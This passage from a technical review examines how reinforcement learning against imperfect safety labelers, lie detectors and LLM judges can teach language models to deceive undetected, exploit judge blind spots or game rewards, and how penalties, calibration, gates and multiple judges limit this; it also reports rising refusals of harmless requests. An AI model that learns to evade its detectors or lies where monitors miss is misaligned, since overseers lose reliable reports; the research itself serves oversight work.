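where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancies. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the proxy reward must improve by more than 0.44 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement.

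The theorem uses occupancies because similar actions can lead to very different states. In one of the paper's simulations, a policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the original in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The table shows true reward, where higher is better.

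| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic control (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 | −1.25 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −47.6 | −1.15 | same as actions |

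The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that gives a single response, because the policy doesn't affect the prompt, but they differ for an agent that takes many steps. Every penalty prevented the disaster that occurred without one, but in the glucose task only the occupancy penalties improved on the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer with only a flawed labeler couldn't measure.

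### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025) report the main experiment on closeness to known behaviour and labeler errors in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts those facts. They used 5% of it to train a lie detector, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The detector then helped to label the rest.

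The set-up imitates a developer with two kinds of human labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie unless the detector flags it. Expensive labellers review the flagged answers and reject the lies. An undetected lie has a reward of 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These rewards determine how often each answer is preferred, so an undetected lie is preferred to a true answer about 73% of the time.

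Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B on these labels with two methods, starting from the same fine-tuned reference model each time. GRPO is on-policy, so the model writes its own answers during training, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy, so the model learns only from the fixed pairs of answers. The detection rate below is one minus the detector's miss rate on the dataset.

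| Method | Detection rate | KL coefficient β | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | below about 70–75% | 0.1 | over 85% |
| GRPO | 95% | 0.1 | 8% |
| GRPO | about 68% | below 0.05 | about 90%, nearly all undetected |
| GRPO | about 68% | high | close to 0% |
| DPO | realistic rates | default | under 25% |
| DPO | about 90% | very low | under 10% |

For this detector, adjusting the threshold to allow slightly more false alarms was enough to switch the policy from lying to honesty. Raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% increased the detection rate from about 68% to about 91%. A detection rate above 99% would have required a false-alarm rate of more than 10%.

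The low figures are imprecise because GPT-4o decided which answers were deceptive. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so it can't reliably distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 3%. The original Llama model already lied in about 22% of its answers, partly because in some of the background facts someone was forcing the assistant to lie. DPO's rate of up to 25% is therefore close to the original model's.

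### On-policy and off-policy training

Lying at random is a poor strategy under these rewards. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3t. At a detection rate of 57%, that is 0.29, compared with 1 for the truth. Yet a model trained using GRPO with such a detector lied in 93 of 100 answers, so it must have learned to favour lies that the detector missed.

DPO gives a model much less opportunity to learn which of its lies succeed, because each question comes with a single pair of answers and the model can't compare several lies of its own. Cundy and Gleave found that models trained with DPO lied gradually more often as detection became worse, roughly as they would if they had learned only how often the labels preferred lies overall. At a detection rate of 70%, the labels prefer lies about 25% of the time.

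Off-policy training isn't safer in general. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation with both kinds of method, but on-policy methods usually performed better at the same KL divergence. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) notes that off-policy methods deteriorate more when training goes too far. These comparisons concern the overall quality of responses, whereas the lie detector experiment concerns one kind of miss that a model has to search for, so a model that searches less does less harm.

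The comparison of KL strengths is also incomplete. DPO stayed honest at very low values of β, but Cundy and Gleave tested this at a detection rate of about 90%, where β made little difference to GRPO either. Testing DPO at a detection rate of 68% would be more informative.

### The undetected lie is still the best-paid answer

Cundy and Gleave point out that none of these settings removes the incentive to lie. An undetected lie earns 2 and the truth earns 1, whatever the detection rate. A KL term changes the best policy only if it outweighs that difference.

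Keeping the policy close to the reference model limits the damage only if β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, is large enough. The exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also derives, weights each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward / β). Suppose the reference model lies in 10% of its answers and the detector catches 95% of those lies. Undetected lies then make up 0.5% of its answers, and true answers make up 90%. If an undetected lie earns 1 more reward than a true answer, then at β = 0.1 its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times greater, and the best policy gives undetected lies 99% of the time. At β = 1 the factor is only 2.7, and undetected lies make up about 1.5% of answers.

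This calculation uses the nominal rewards, whereas GRPO rescales them and the reward model has its own scale. Even so, the gap between 99% and the measured 8% is large enough to suggest that the honest models hadn't reached the best policy, and that the KL term was not the main reason for their honesty. The experiments at a detection rate of about 90% support this, because weakening the KL term had much less effect there. Cundy and Gleave attribute the honesty in that case to the reward model, which didn't learn to recognise the few undetected lies in its training data.

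Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the exact rewards instead of on noisy preferences. As expected, this better model made matters worse, and GRPO needed a higher detection rate to produce honest policies. Close to 25% of answers were deceptive at a detection rate of 88%, and about 90% were at a rate of 70%. The reward model recognised only about 35% of undetected lies at the higher detection rate and 55% at the lower one. They doubt that this difference alone explains such a large increase in lying.

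False alarms were a problem in a variant without expensive labelers, where every flagged answer, true or not, had a reward of −1. Most safety labelers work more like this, because nobody reviews each flag. Most policies were honest at detection rates of 80% to 90%, but lying became more common again above 90%, where false alarms were more frequent. One run at 95% lied far more than the others. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about the detector, but they call these results preliminary.

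### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning goes further by training the policy only on a fixed record of past behaviour, without letting it act. People can audit the safety labels in that record once, because training adds no new behaviour for the labeler to misjudge. The policy could still produce such behaviour when it starts to act after training.

Keeping the policy close to recorded behaviour isn't enough if some of that behaviour is unsafe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 26 simulated driving and robot tasks. A policy that imitated the whole dataset exceeded the cost limit on every task. The paper's own method, FOCAL, kept its average cost within the limit on all 26.

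FOCAL adds a learned hazard critic, which predicts the worst safety violation that will follow an action. Training pushes the policy towards higher reward in situations that the critic rates as safe, and towards lower predicted hazard elsewhere. In both cases, a further term keeps the policy's actions near those in the dataset. At run time, FOCAL draws 16 candidate actions, discards those that the critic flags and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If the critic flags them all, FOCAL takes the one with the lowest predicted hazard.

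Keswani and colleagues measured the critic's errors on the actions the trained policy took. They count "safe" as the positive class, so their false positives are misses and false negatives are false alarms.

| Task | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% | 0.42 |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% | 0.47 |
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% | 0.66 |
| SwimmerVelocity | no unsafe steps | 20.3% | – |
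| AntVelocity | no unsafe steps | 9.2% | – |

Keswani and colleagues counted a step as unsafe if any violation followed later in the episode, so some of the critic's misses may reflect a later bad action rather than a wrong judgement at the time. The published figures imply that missed unsafe steps made up about 3.5% of all steps on DroneRun and 5.8% on AntCircle. Average cost was still only 58% and 76% of the limit, respectively. A critic that misses a quarter of unsafe steps can therefore be accurate enough to keep average cost within a limit, but they say that it doesn't guarantee safety in each state.

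These errors arose even though the simulator supplied the true cost. If a learned labeler had labeled the dataset instead, its misses would have added to the critic's errors.

Drawing more candidates loosens the restriction. With N draws, no action can become more than N times as likely in a given state as it was under the policy that supplied the draws. The ratio of these two probabilities is w for a single step. If 1% of draws are hazards that the critic misses, the chance that the candidates include at least one is 15% with 16 draws and 47% with 64. Choosing the highest predicted reward would then favour the hazard whenever it yields more reward than safe actions. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that selecting the best of many responses with an imperfect reward model leads to reward hacking when N is large.

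FOCAL showed no sign of this with up to 64 candidates.

| Task | Cost, 1 candidate | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Hopper | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The limit is 1.00 in these units. On three further tasks the cost was zero at every setting. More candidates apparently helped by making it more likely that at least one was safe. But Keswani and colleagues did not measure the critic's misses on any of these five tasks. Repeating the test on DroneRun and AntCircle, where misses are common, would better show whether selection exploits them.

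Staying close to cautious behaviour can also reduce reward. When the researchers kept only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost, FOCAL still had no violations on the three tasks they tried. Its normalised return fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper and from 0.81 to 0.46 on AntVelocity, but hardly changed on HalfCheetah.

### Larger models, weaker penalties and longer training

Cundy and Gleave only partly varied the conditions that determine whether this kind of honesty lasts. They found no clear trend across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models could improve the outcome, because detectors that read their activations are slightly more accurate, or worsen it, because larger reward models may learn to recognise undetected lies from fewer examples.

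*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a follow-up, reports on part of this test. At a detection rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% with 1-billion-parameter models to 14% with 405-billion-parameter ones. The decline is encouraging, but 14% is still high. If the largest model had begun by lying in 22% of its answers, as the 8-billion-parameter Llama did, undetected lies would have made up 0.22% of its answers at first. For that share to reach 14%, w would have to be at least 64.

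Developers already commonly weaken the KL term or leave it out. *DAPO* (2025) omits it because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from where it started. Egashira and colleagues used this algorithm in their arithmetic experiments, so the collapses in those experiments don't show what a KL term would have prevented. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) says the developers removed the term because it restricted exploration and took extra computation. The main training runs in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) also have no KL term. Developers who drop the term lose the protection that kept models trained with GRPO honest at a detection rate of 68%.

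Training length is the least explored condition. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs covered 150,000 answers, or about 290 batches. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one model began to exploit its judge only at step 478. A decisive test would take the large models from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, hold the detection rate at 95% or above, lower β in stages to zero and train for several thousand steps. A sample of answers would get trusted labels throughout. If undetected lies stayed rare at β = 0, a good detector would be enough without keeping the policy close to known behaviour. If they spread late in training, and sooner at lower β, that would mean the shorter runs stayed honest only because they ended before the lies could spread.

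## Do the labeler's probabilities show where it is wrong?

Developers would have less need to restrict the policy if the labeler's output showed which verdicts to distrust. Many labelers output a probability that an action is unsafe, and a value near one half indicates uncertainty. If all the errors were among the uncertain verdicts, developers could have people or a stronger model check those, and could accept the rest.

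Training can use the probabilities in three ways. Suppose a labeler gives three actions a 2%, a 30% and a 90% chance of being unsafe. Summing these gives an expected number of unsafe actions, 1.22, which the algorithm can compare with the budget. A 50% threshold flags only the 90% action, for a count of 1. A confidence gate accepts a verdict only when the labeler's confidence, the larger of p and 1 − p, is high enough. A gate set at 93% accepts the verdict on the 2% action and sends the other two actions to a stronger judge.

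### Choosing a threshold

Let a miss do harm m and a false alarm do harm f. Passing an action that is unsafe with probability p has an expected harm of pm, and flagging it has an expected harm of (1 − p)f. Flagging is therefore better when

p > f / (f + m),

a rule that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits to Elkan. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

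The rule needs accurate probabilities near the threshold. An overconfident labeler gives values too close to zero or one. Suppose it squares the odds, so that a true risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) comes out as 1.2% (1 to 81). With a threshold of 5%, it then passes every action with a true risk below 18.7%. An underconfident labeler gives values too close to one half. If it takes the square root of the odds, the same threshold flags every action with a true risk above 0.28%, including many that should pass. Neither distortion changes any verdict at a threshold of 50%, so an accuracy test at that threshold can't reveal them.

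Overconfidence is common. Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators in *Safety-Flag*, and all six were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by one fitted number, cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Dividing by two would exactly undo the squared odds above. But temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't help when a harmful item scores lower than a harmless one.

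For some labelers, changing the threshold changes almost no verdicts. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. The conformal thresholds described earlier work without calibrated probabilities, but only if the scores vary.

### Summing probabilities under a budget

When training sums the probabilities, the constraint depends only on their average. If that average is too high by b, the effective budget falls from d to d − b, as with the constant bias described earlier. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) describes the two extremes. If d − b is lower than any policy can reach, the multiplier rises to its cap. If b is so negative that the policy already appears to be within budget, the multiplier falls to zero and the constraint has no effect.

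Han trained a small vision-language model with budgets of 10% for harmful answers and 10% for refusals of harmless requests. A 4-billion-parameter model supplied the probabilities, which averaged 18% for refusal on responses where the labelled rate was 2%, so b was 0.16 and the effective refusal budget was −6%. The multiplier on refusals kept rising, which pushed the model to answer more requests, including harmful ones.

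Han then fitted a map from the scores to labelled frequencies and used the mapped values in the penalty and the constraint. Over three seeds, the rate of harmful answers on held-out attacks averaged 8.9% without a budget, 7.6% with the raw probabilities and 4.8% with the mapped ones. Another language model supplied the labels and agreed well with a human annotator on 200 responses.

A further test changed the probabilities without changing their order, and showed that training can enforce the wrong budget even when the labeler ranks responses well. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 made them all larger, and both multipliers climbed to their cap of 10 in every seed. Cubing the original probabilities made them all smaller, and the multiplier on harm returned to zero. 12.2% of answers were then harmful, compared with 7.5% with the unaltered probabilities.

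Calibration alone wasn't enough with ordinary GRPO. On a harmful prompt the reward was 1 − (1 + λ)p, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the factor 1 + λ, so harmful answers stayed at 10.2% even as the multiplier λ rose. The successful runs standardised reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier.

### Calibrated on average and wrong about each kind

A labeler can be perfectly calibrated on its test data and still give a policy the wrong incentive. Suppose a labeler gives every road crossing by a delivery robot a 2% chance of being unsafe. In fact, crossings on quiet roads are always safe, and crossings on busy roads are unsafe 20% of the time. The test data contain nine quiet crossings for each busy one, so the average rate of unsafe crossings is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20% = 2%, which matches the labeler's prediction.

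If busy roads are quicker, training moves the robot onto them, because both kinds of crossing have the same labelled cost. Once it uses only busy roads, its true rate is 20% but its labelled rate is still 2%, so it appears to meet a 5% budget. The labeler's confidence is 98% for both kinds of crossing, so no threshold separates them, and a gate at 93% passes both.

*Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the term "grouping loss" for this kind of error, where cases with the same stated probability have different true probabilities and the differences cancel in the average. One remedy is multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be right within many overlapping groups as well as overall. If busy roads were one of these groups, their stated risk would rise to 20%. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that a multicalibrated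 predictor stays calibrated when the mix of cases changes, provided the groups are rich enough to describe the change. Like separate conformal thresholds for each kind of hazard, multicalibration works only for groups that developers know to include.

Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, does not show these differences. It sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins. In Hu's comparison, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error of the five ranked models, at 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful content, more than any other.

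In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured how well calibration holds up during training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, and the reward was a larger model's probability that each answer was correct. They had calibrated the larger model on answers from four other language models. Over 25,600 training answers, its calibration error was 0.074, and the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy.

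On problems that the model mostly failed, the same reward became overconfident, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. A safety labeler with this fault would understate danger in the cases where the policy is most often unsafe. However, the change of problems caused the overconfidence, not the 100 training steps on the full set. Each setting had only one seed, and the task gave the policy no reason to seek out errors.

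Han's labeler shows both patterns. Its bias on refusals stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout training, while its bias on harm changed with the policy. Han therefore fitted the map to responses from every stage of an earlier run, not just the start. In a later run that used the map, the estimates stayed within 3 points of the labeled rates from step 20 until the run ended at step 80.

### A well-calibrated judge with confident misses

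*Jev-as-a-Reward*, by Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of a probabilistic safety judge used as a reward. The judge, Jev, is a commercial model that outputs only a probability in answer to a fixed question, in this case whether a response meaningfully helps to cause harm. They set the confidence gate at 93%, the lowest level at which Jev's verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration examples. Responses to which Jev assigned a risk below 7% therefore passed without further checks.

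On 1,609 responses with human labels, Jev's calibration error was 0.014, far lower than in the studies above. Yet it labeled 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) safe with high confidence. It labeled no safe response harmful with high confidence. A newer version of Jev made 29 confident misses and also no confident false alarms.

These figures are compatible because calibration depends on how often a pass is wrong, the miss rate is the share of harmful responses that pass, and most responses were harmless. About 1,300 responses received a confident verdict, so the 30 misses were a little over 2% of them. A stated risk of a few per cent is about right for that group as a whole, even though the group contains a ninth of all the harmful responses.

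The low error also applies only to one question and one kind of data. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) measured an error of 0.168 when several labels could apply to the same text, because Jev output "yes" too often.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

Raising the gate catches more of the confident misses, at a growing price.

| Responses sent to the stronger judge | Harmful responses confidently passed |
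|---|---|
| 19.4% | 30 of 267 (11.2%) |
| 30% | 15 of 267 (5.6%) |
| 63% | about 5 of 267 (1.9%) |

Going from 19.4% to 30% sends about 11 more responses for each miss it keeps from passing the gate. Going from 30% to 63% sends about 53. The last row has a gate of 99%, and Jev can't go much further because, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), its probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and never fall below 0.01. A stricter gate would therefore send every response that Jev considers safe. The extra checks also help only if the stronger judge recognises the harm, and other judges miss many of the same responses.

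Gates work well on some ordinary tasks. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev to choose the better of two answers and sent doubtful pairs, 31% of the 1,610, to GPT-6. The combination cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone and was 0.9 points more accurate. But Jev's confidence was less reliable when the worse answer had the more elaborate style. Among verdicts with at least 90% confidence, 7.9% were wrong on these pairs, compared with 1.5% on pairs where style favoured the better answer. Training could teach a policy to write in that style if doing so led to more favourable verdicts.

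Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a gate during reinforcement learning that sent uncertain comparisons to a strong LLM judge. On reward-model benchmarks, this worked better than sending the same number of comparisons chosen at random. The result shows that uncertainty is informative, but not that confident comparisons are safe to leave unchecked.

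A developer can't measure those unchecked errors with the same judge. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, repeatedly trained a small model on stronger models' corrections of answers that a verifier had rejected. The error rate measured with the verifier stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

### The share of harm that passes and its amount

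Lee and colleagues next tested whether training shifts a model's harmful responses toward ones that Jev passes with high confidence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO for 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. Of the 12,000 prompts, 40% were harmful, 30% were harmless but borderline, and 30% were general instructions. The reward was one minus the probability of harm on harmful prompts, and one minus the probability of refusal on the others. Some runs added a helpfulness score on the harmless prompts.

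Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, labelled the responses only for measurement. Lee and colleagues used these labels to calculate two quantities. The share is the proportion of harmful responses that Jev confidently passes. The amount is the number of these confidently passed responses divided by the number of all responses to harmful prompts. Suppose Jev flags 100 harmful responses and confidently passes 10. If training removes 90 of the flagged responses and 5 of the passed ones, the share rises from 9% to 33% while the amount halves.

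The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 on Llama, using Qwen3Guard's labels. In the binary runs, the reward on harmful prompts was one if Jev's probability of harm was below 50% and zero otherwise.

| Reward and seed | Harmful responses | Share that passes | Amount that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, seed 42 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, seed 43 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
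| Binary, seed 42 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Binary, seed 43 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs across both models, and significantly in seven. Its share of the total harm rose in nine of the 11, because training removed the harm that Jev recognised faster. Under gpt-oss's labels, the amount of missed harm fell in 10 of the 11.

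This is encouraging, but as in the arithmetic experiments, the policy could gain little reward by exploiting a miss, because a refusal already earns close to the maximum on a harmful prompt. Lee and colleagues added the helpfulness score only on harmless prompts, so they didn't test a policy that earns more reward for harmful help when the judge misclassifies it as safe, as a constrained agent often would.

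A probability reward also did less well when it came from a different judge, the open guard classifier WildGuard. The amount stayed flat according to Qwen3Guard, but according to gpt-oss it rose in both seeds, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the responses behind that increase opened with a refusal but then gave the requested content.

### Probability or binary reward

The binary runs used the same judge, yet passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points. GRPO's normalisation may be one reason. If seven responses to a harmful prompt score 0.99 and a subtly harmful one scores 0.95, dividing by the group's standard deviation puts the harmful response at as large a disadvantage as if it had scored zero. With a binary reward, all eight would score 1 and the model would learn nothing from them. On Llama, all eight rewards were equal in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts in the binary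 runs, compared with 70% to 75% in the matching probability runs.

The evidence for this effect is narrow. Lee and colleagues ran the binary reward only on Llama, with two seeds. When they split the prompts by subject afterwards, the increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and only under Qwen3Guard's labels. Binary verdicts from another judge, gpt-4o-mini, led to increases on Llama and decreases on Qwen, none of them significant.

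Studies of other tasks disagree on whether probabilities make better rewards than discrete labels. In a one-seed pilot for *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), accuracy rose by an average of 9.0 points with a probability reward and 7.3 with a binary one, though the binary reward did better on programming. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports that in empathetic conversation, discrete rewards worked better than continuous ones and delayed reward hacking. Small differences in a score help when they track real differences between responses, but the policy learns the judge's quirks when the differences reflect those instead. Rounding the score removes some of the incentive to learn them. Jev ranks harmful responses well, which may be why its probabilities made the better reward.

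### What people found, and what the attacks showed

Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward and a stronger KL penalty.

| Verdicts of the two models | Responses | Harmful, final human label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev and Qwen3Guard both pass | 98 | 0.1% (reweighted to all such responses) |
| Jev confidently passes, Qwen3Guard flags | 60 | 13.3% |
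| Jev is uncertain | 40 | 22.5% |

Jev's uncertainty was therefore informative, since harm was far more common among the responses it was unsure about than among those that both models passed. The audit also suggests that Qwen3Guard greatly overstated the confident misses. Its flags cover both unsafe and controversial responses, but the amounts above count only the unsafe ones. Of the 18 responses that it labeled unsafe, people judged only two harmful. The amount in these two runs was about 1.1% by Qwen3Guard's labels. At the rate of two in 18, it would be nearer 0.12% by human judgment, although two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

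The two annotators often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). At least one of them called 20 of the 60 disputed responses harmful, but they never both called a confident miss harmful. Many of the disputed responses seem to be cases where people are also unsure what counts as harm. The audit did not cover the binary runs or the early steps, so the finding that binary rewards increase passed harm depends entirely on other models' labels.

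Lee and colleagues also tested the trained models on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of attacks. The table gives results for the final Llama models, with a slash between the two seeds. The last column shows how often another model preferred their answers to the original Llama's.

| Reward | Attacks that succeed | Borderline harmless requests refused | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
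| None (original model) | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Probability | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 22.7% / 34.1% |
| Binary | 16.3% / 16.7% | 9.0% / 24.0% | 27.5% / 33.9% |
| Probability, doubtful cases to gpt-4o-mini | 2.3% / 9.7% | 49.7% / 39.3% | 17.0% / 26.2% |
| Probability with helpfulness score | 1.7% / 3.3% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59.4% / 53.2% |

The binary reward reduced successful attacks by over 40%, so a developer who looked only at this benchmark would have missed the increase in passed harm. The binary reward did clearly worse than the probability reward in one seed but barely worse in the other. Single checkpoints are also unreliable. The probability run that ended at 15.3% was at 1.3% a hundred steps earlier.

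Sending doubtful cases to gpt-4o-mini mainly added refusals. Among the responses Jev was uncertain about in the human audit, gpt-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful ones but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones, so its J was only about 0.2. Because a gate selects the hardest cases, a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses overstates its accuracy on the cases it is sent.

On Qwen, the probability reward cut successful attacks from 24.0% to about 5% in both seeds, while refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one seed and 76.9% in the other. Both models are small by current standards, and every run used the same training algorithm and updated only a small set of added weights. Larger models trained for longer might find more of the responses that Jev passes with high confidence.

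## Does a second labeler catch what the first one misses?

A confidence gate sends only low-confidence verdicts to a stronger judge, so a hazard that the labeler confidently labels safe gets no further check. A developer could instead run two labelers on every action and flag the action if either one labels it unsafe. A hazard then gets through only if both labelers miss it, and how often that happens depends on how much their errors overlap.

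### The joint miss rate

Suppose labelers A and B both have a miss rate of m. For a random unsafe action, let X be one if A misses it and zero otherwise, and let Y be the same for B. Both variables have a variance of m(1 − m), and their covariance is the probability that both labelers miss, minus m². The correlation r is the covariance divided by the variance, so

P(both miss) = m² + r · m(1 − m).

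Dividing by m gives the chance that B misses an action that A has already missed, which is m + r(1 − m).

For a safe action, the same rule gives the chance that both labelers raise a false alarm, with the false-alarm rate a in place of m. The pair flags an action when either labeler does, so its false-alarm rate is 2a minus that chance. The table uses a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5% for each labeler, with the same correlation for both kinds of error.

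| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of A's misses that B catches | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 7.4% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% | 5.95% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 5% |

Extra false alarms use up the budget. The labeler from the earlier example, with a 20% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, allowed 3.85 unsafe steps per 100 at a budget of 5. Two such labelers with independent errors would miss only 4% of unsafe steps but flag 3.96% of safe ones. A perfectly safe policy would then use 3.96 of the budget's 5 units, leaving room for about 1.1 unsafe steps per 100. The developer would have to correct the budget again for the pair.

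A majority vote among three labelers avoids this trade-off if their errors are independent. At the rates in the table, it would miss 2.8% of hazards and flag 0.7% of safe actions, so both kinds of error would fall.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Correlation removes much of the benefit of voting. The average of k votes with a pairwise correlation of r varies as much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

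independent votes. This is the effective number of votes. At r = 0.5, two labelers are worth 1.33 votes, and even a very large panel is worth less than 2.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how many independent votes nine language models from seven model families were worth. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes.

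The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced an expected 0.04 such pairs.

Ambiguous sentences could explain some of the overlap, because the "right" answer is sometimes only the view of a narrow majority. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the panel's worth on the full set to 1.94 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

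Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Gupta and Joshi's method, which models what the judges have in common, beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither study used its methods to train a policy.

The effective number of votes describes an average or a majority, so it understates how much a panel can help when one objection is enough to flag an action. Each of Kohli's nine judges was wrong on about 32% of the pairs, but all nine were wrong on only 5.1%. Flagging on one objection would also raise many more false alarms, since only 29% of the pairs had no wrong vote.

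### Where shared errors come from

Two labelers developed separately can still miss the same hazards, because some hazards are harder to recognise. Suppose each labeler misses 1% of ordinary hazards and 91% of a rare kind that makes up a tenth of the total, and that their errors are independent within each kind. Each labeler then misses 10% of hazards overall, and both miss the same 8.3%, so the correlation between their errors is 0.81.

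If an encoding of a scene leaves out the danger, every classifier that reads it will miss that danger, however many there are. Two of the maze encoders largely left out the danger in this way. A labeler trained on another model's labels will also learn that model's mistakes.

Models that share training data or a base model may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Sharing a developer raised agreement in the first dataset by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8.

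Using a second labeler from another company is a weak safeguard against shared errors. Kohli found that errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between judges from different families, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers.

Kim and colleagues' figures don't directly give a joint miss rate. With only two possible labels, two wrong verdicts always agree, so the joint miss rate depends on whether the labelers are wrong about the same actions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are after subtracting the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

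A more accurate pair of labelers can be the better choice even when their misses are more correlated. If two labelers each miss 5% of hazards and their misses have a correlation of 0.8, about 4% of hazards are missed by both. If each misses 10% and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 5.5%.

The policy can share errors with its labelers too. Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A judge tends to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself, so a labeler built on the policy's own base model may overlook the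 mistakes the policy is most likely to make.

### Shared misses among safety labelers

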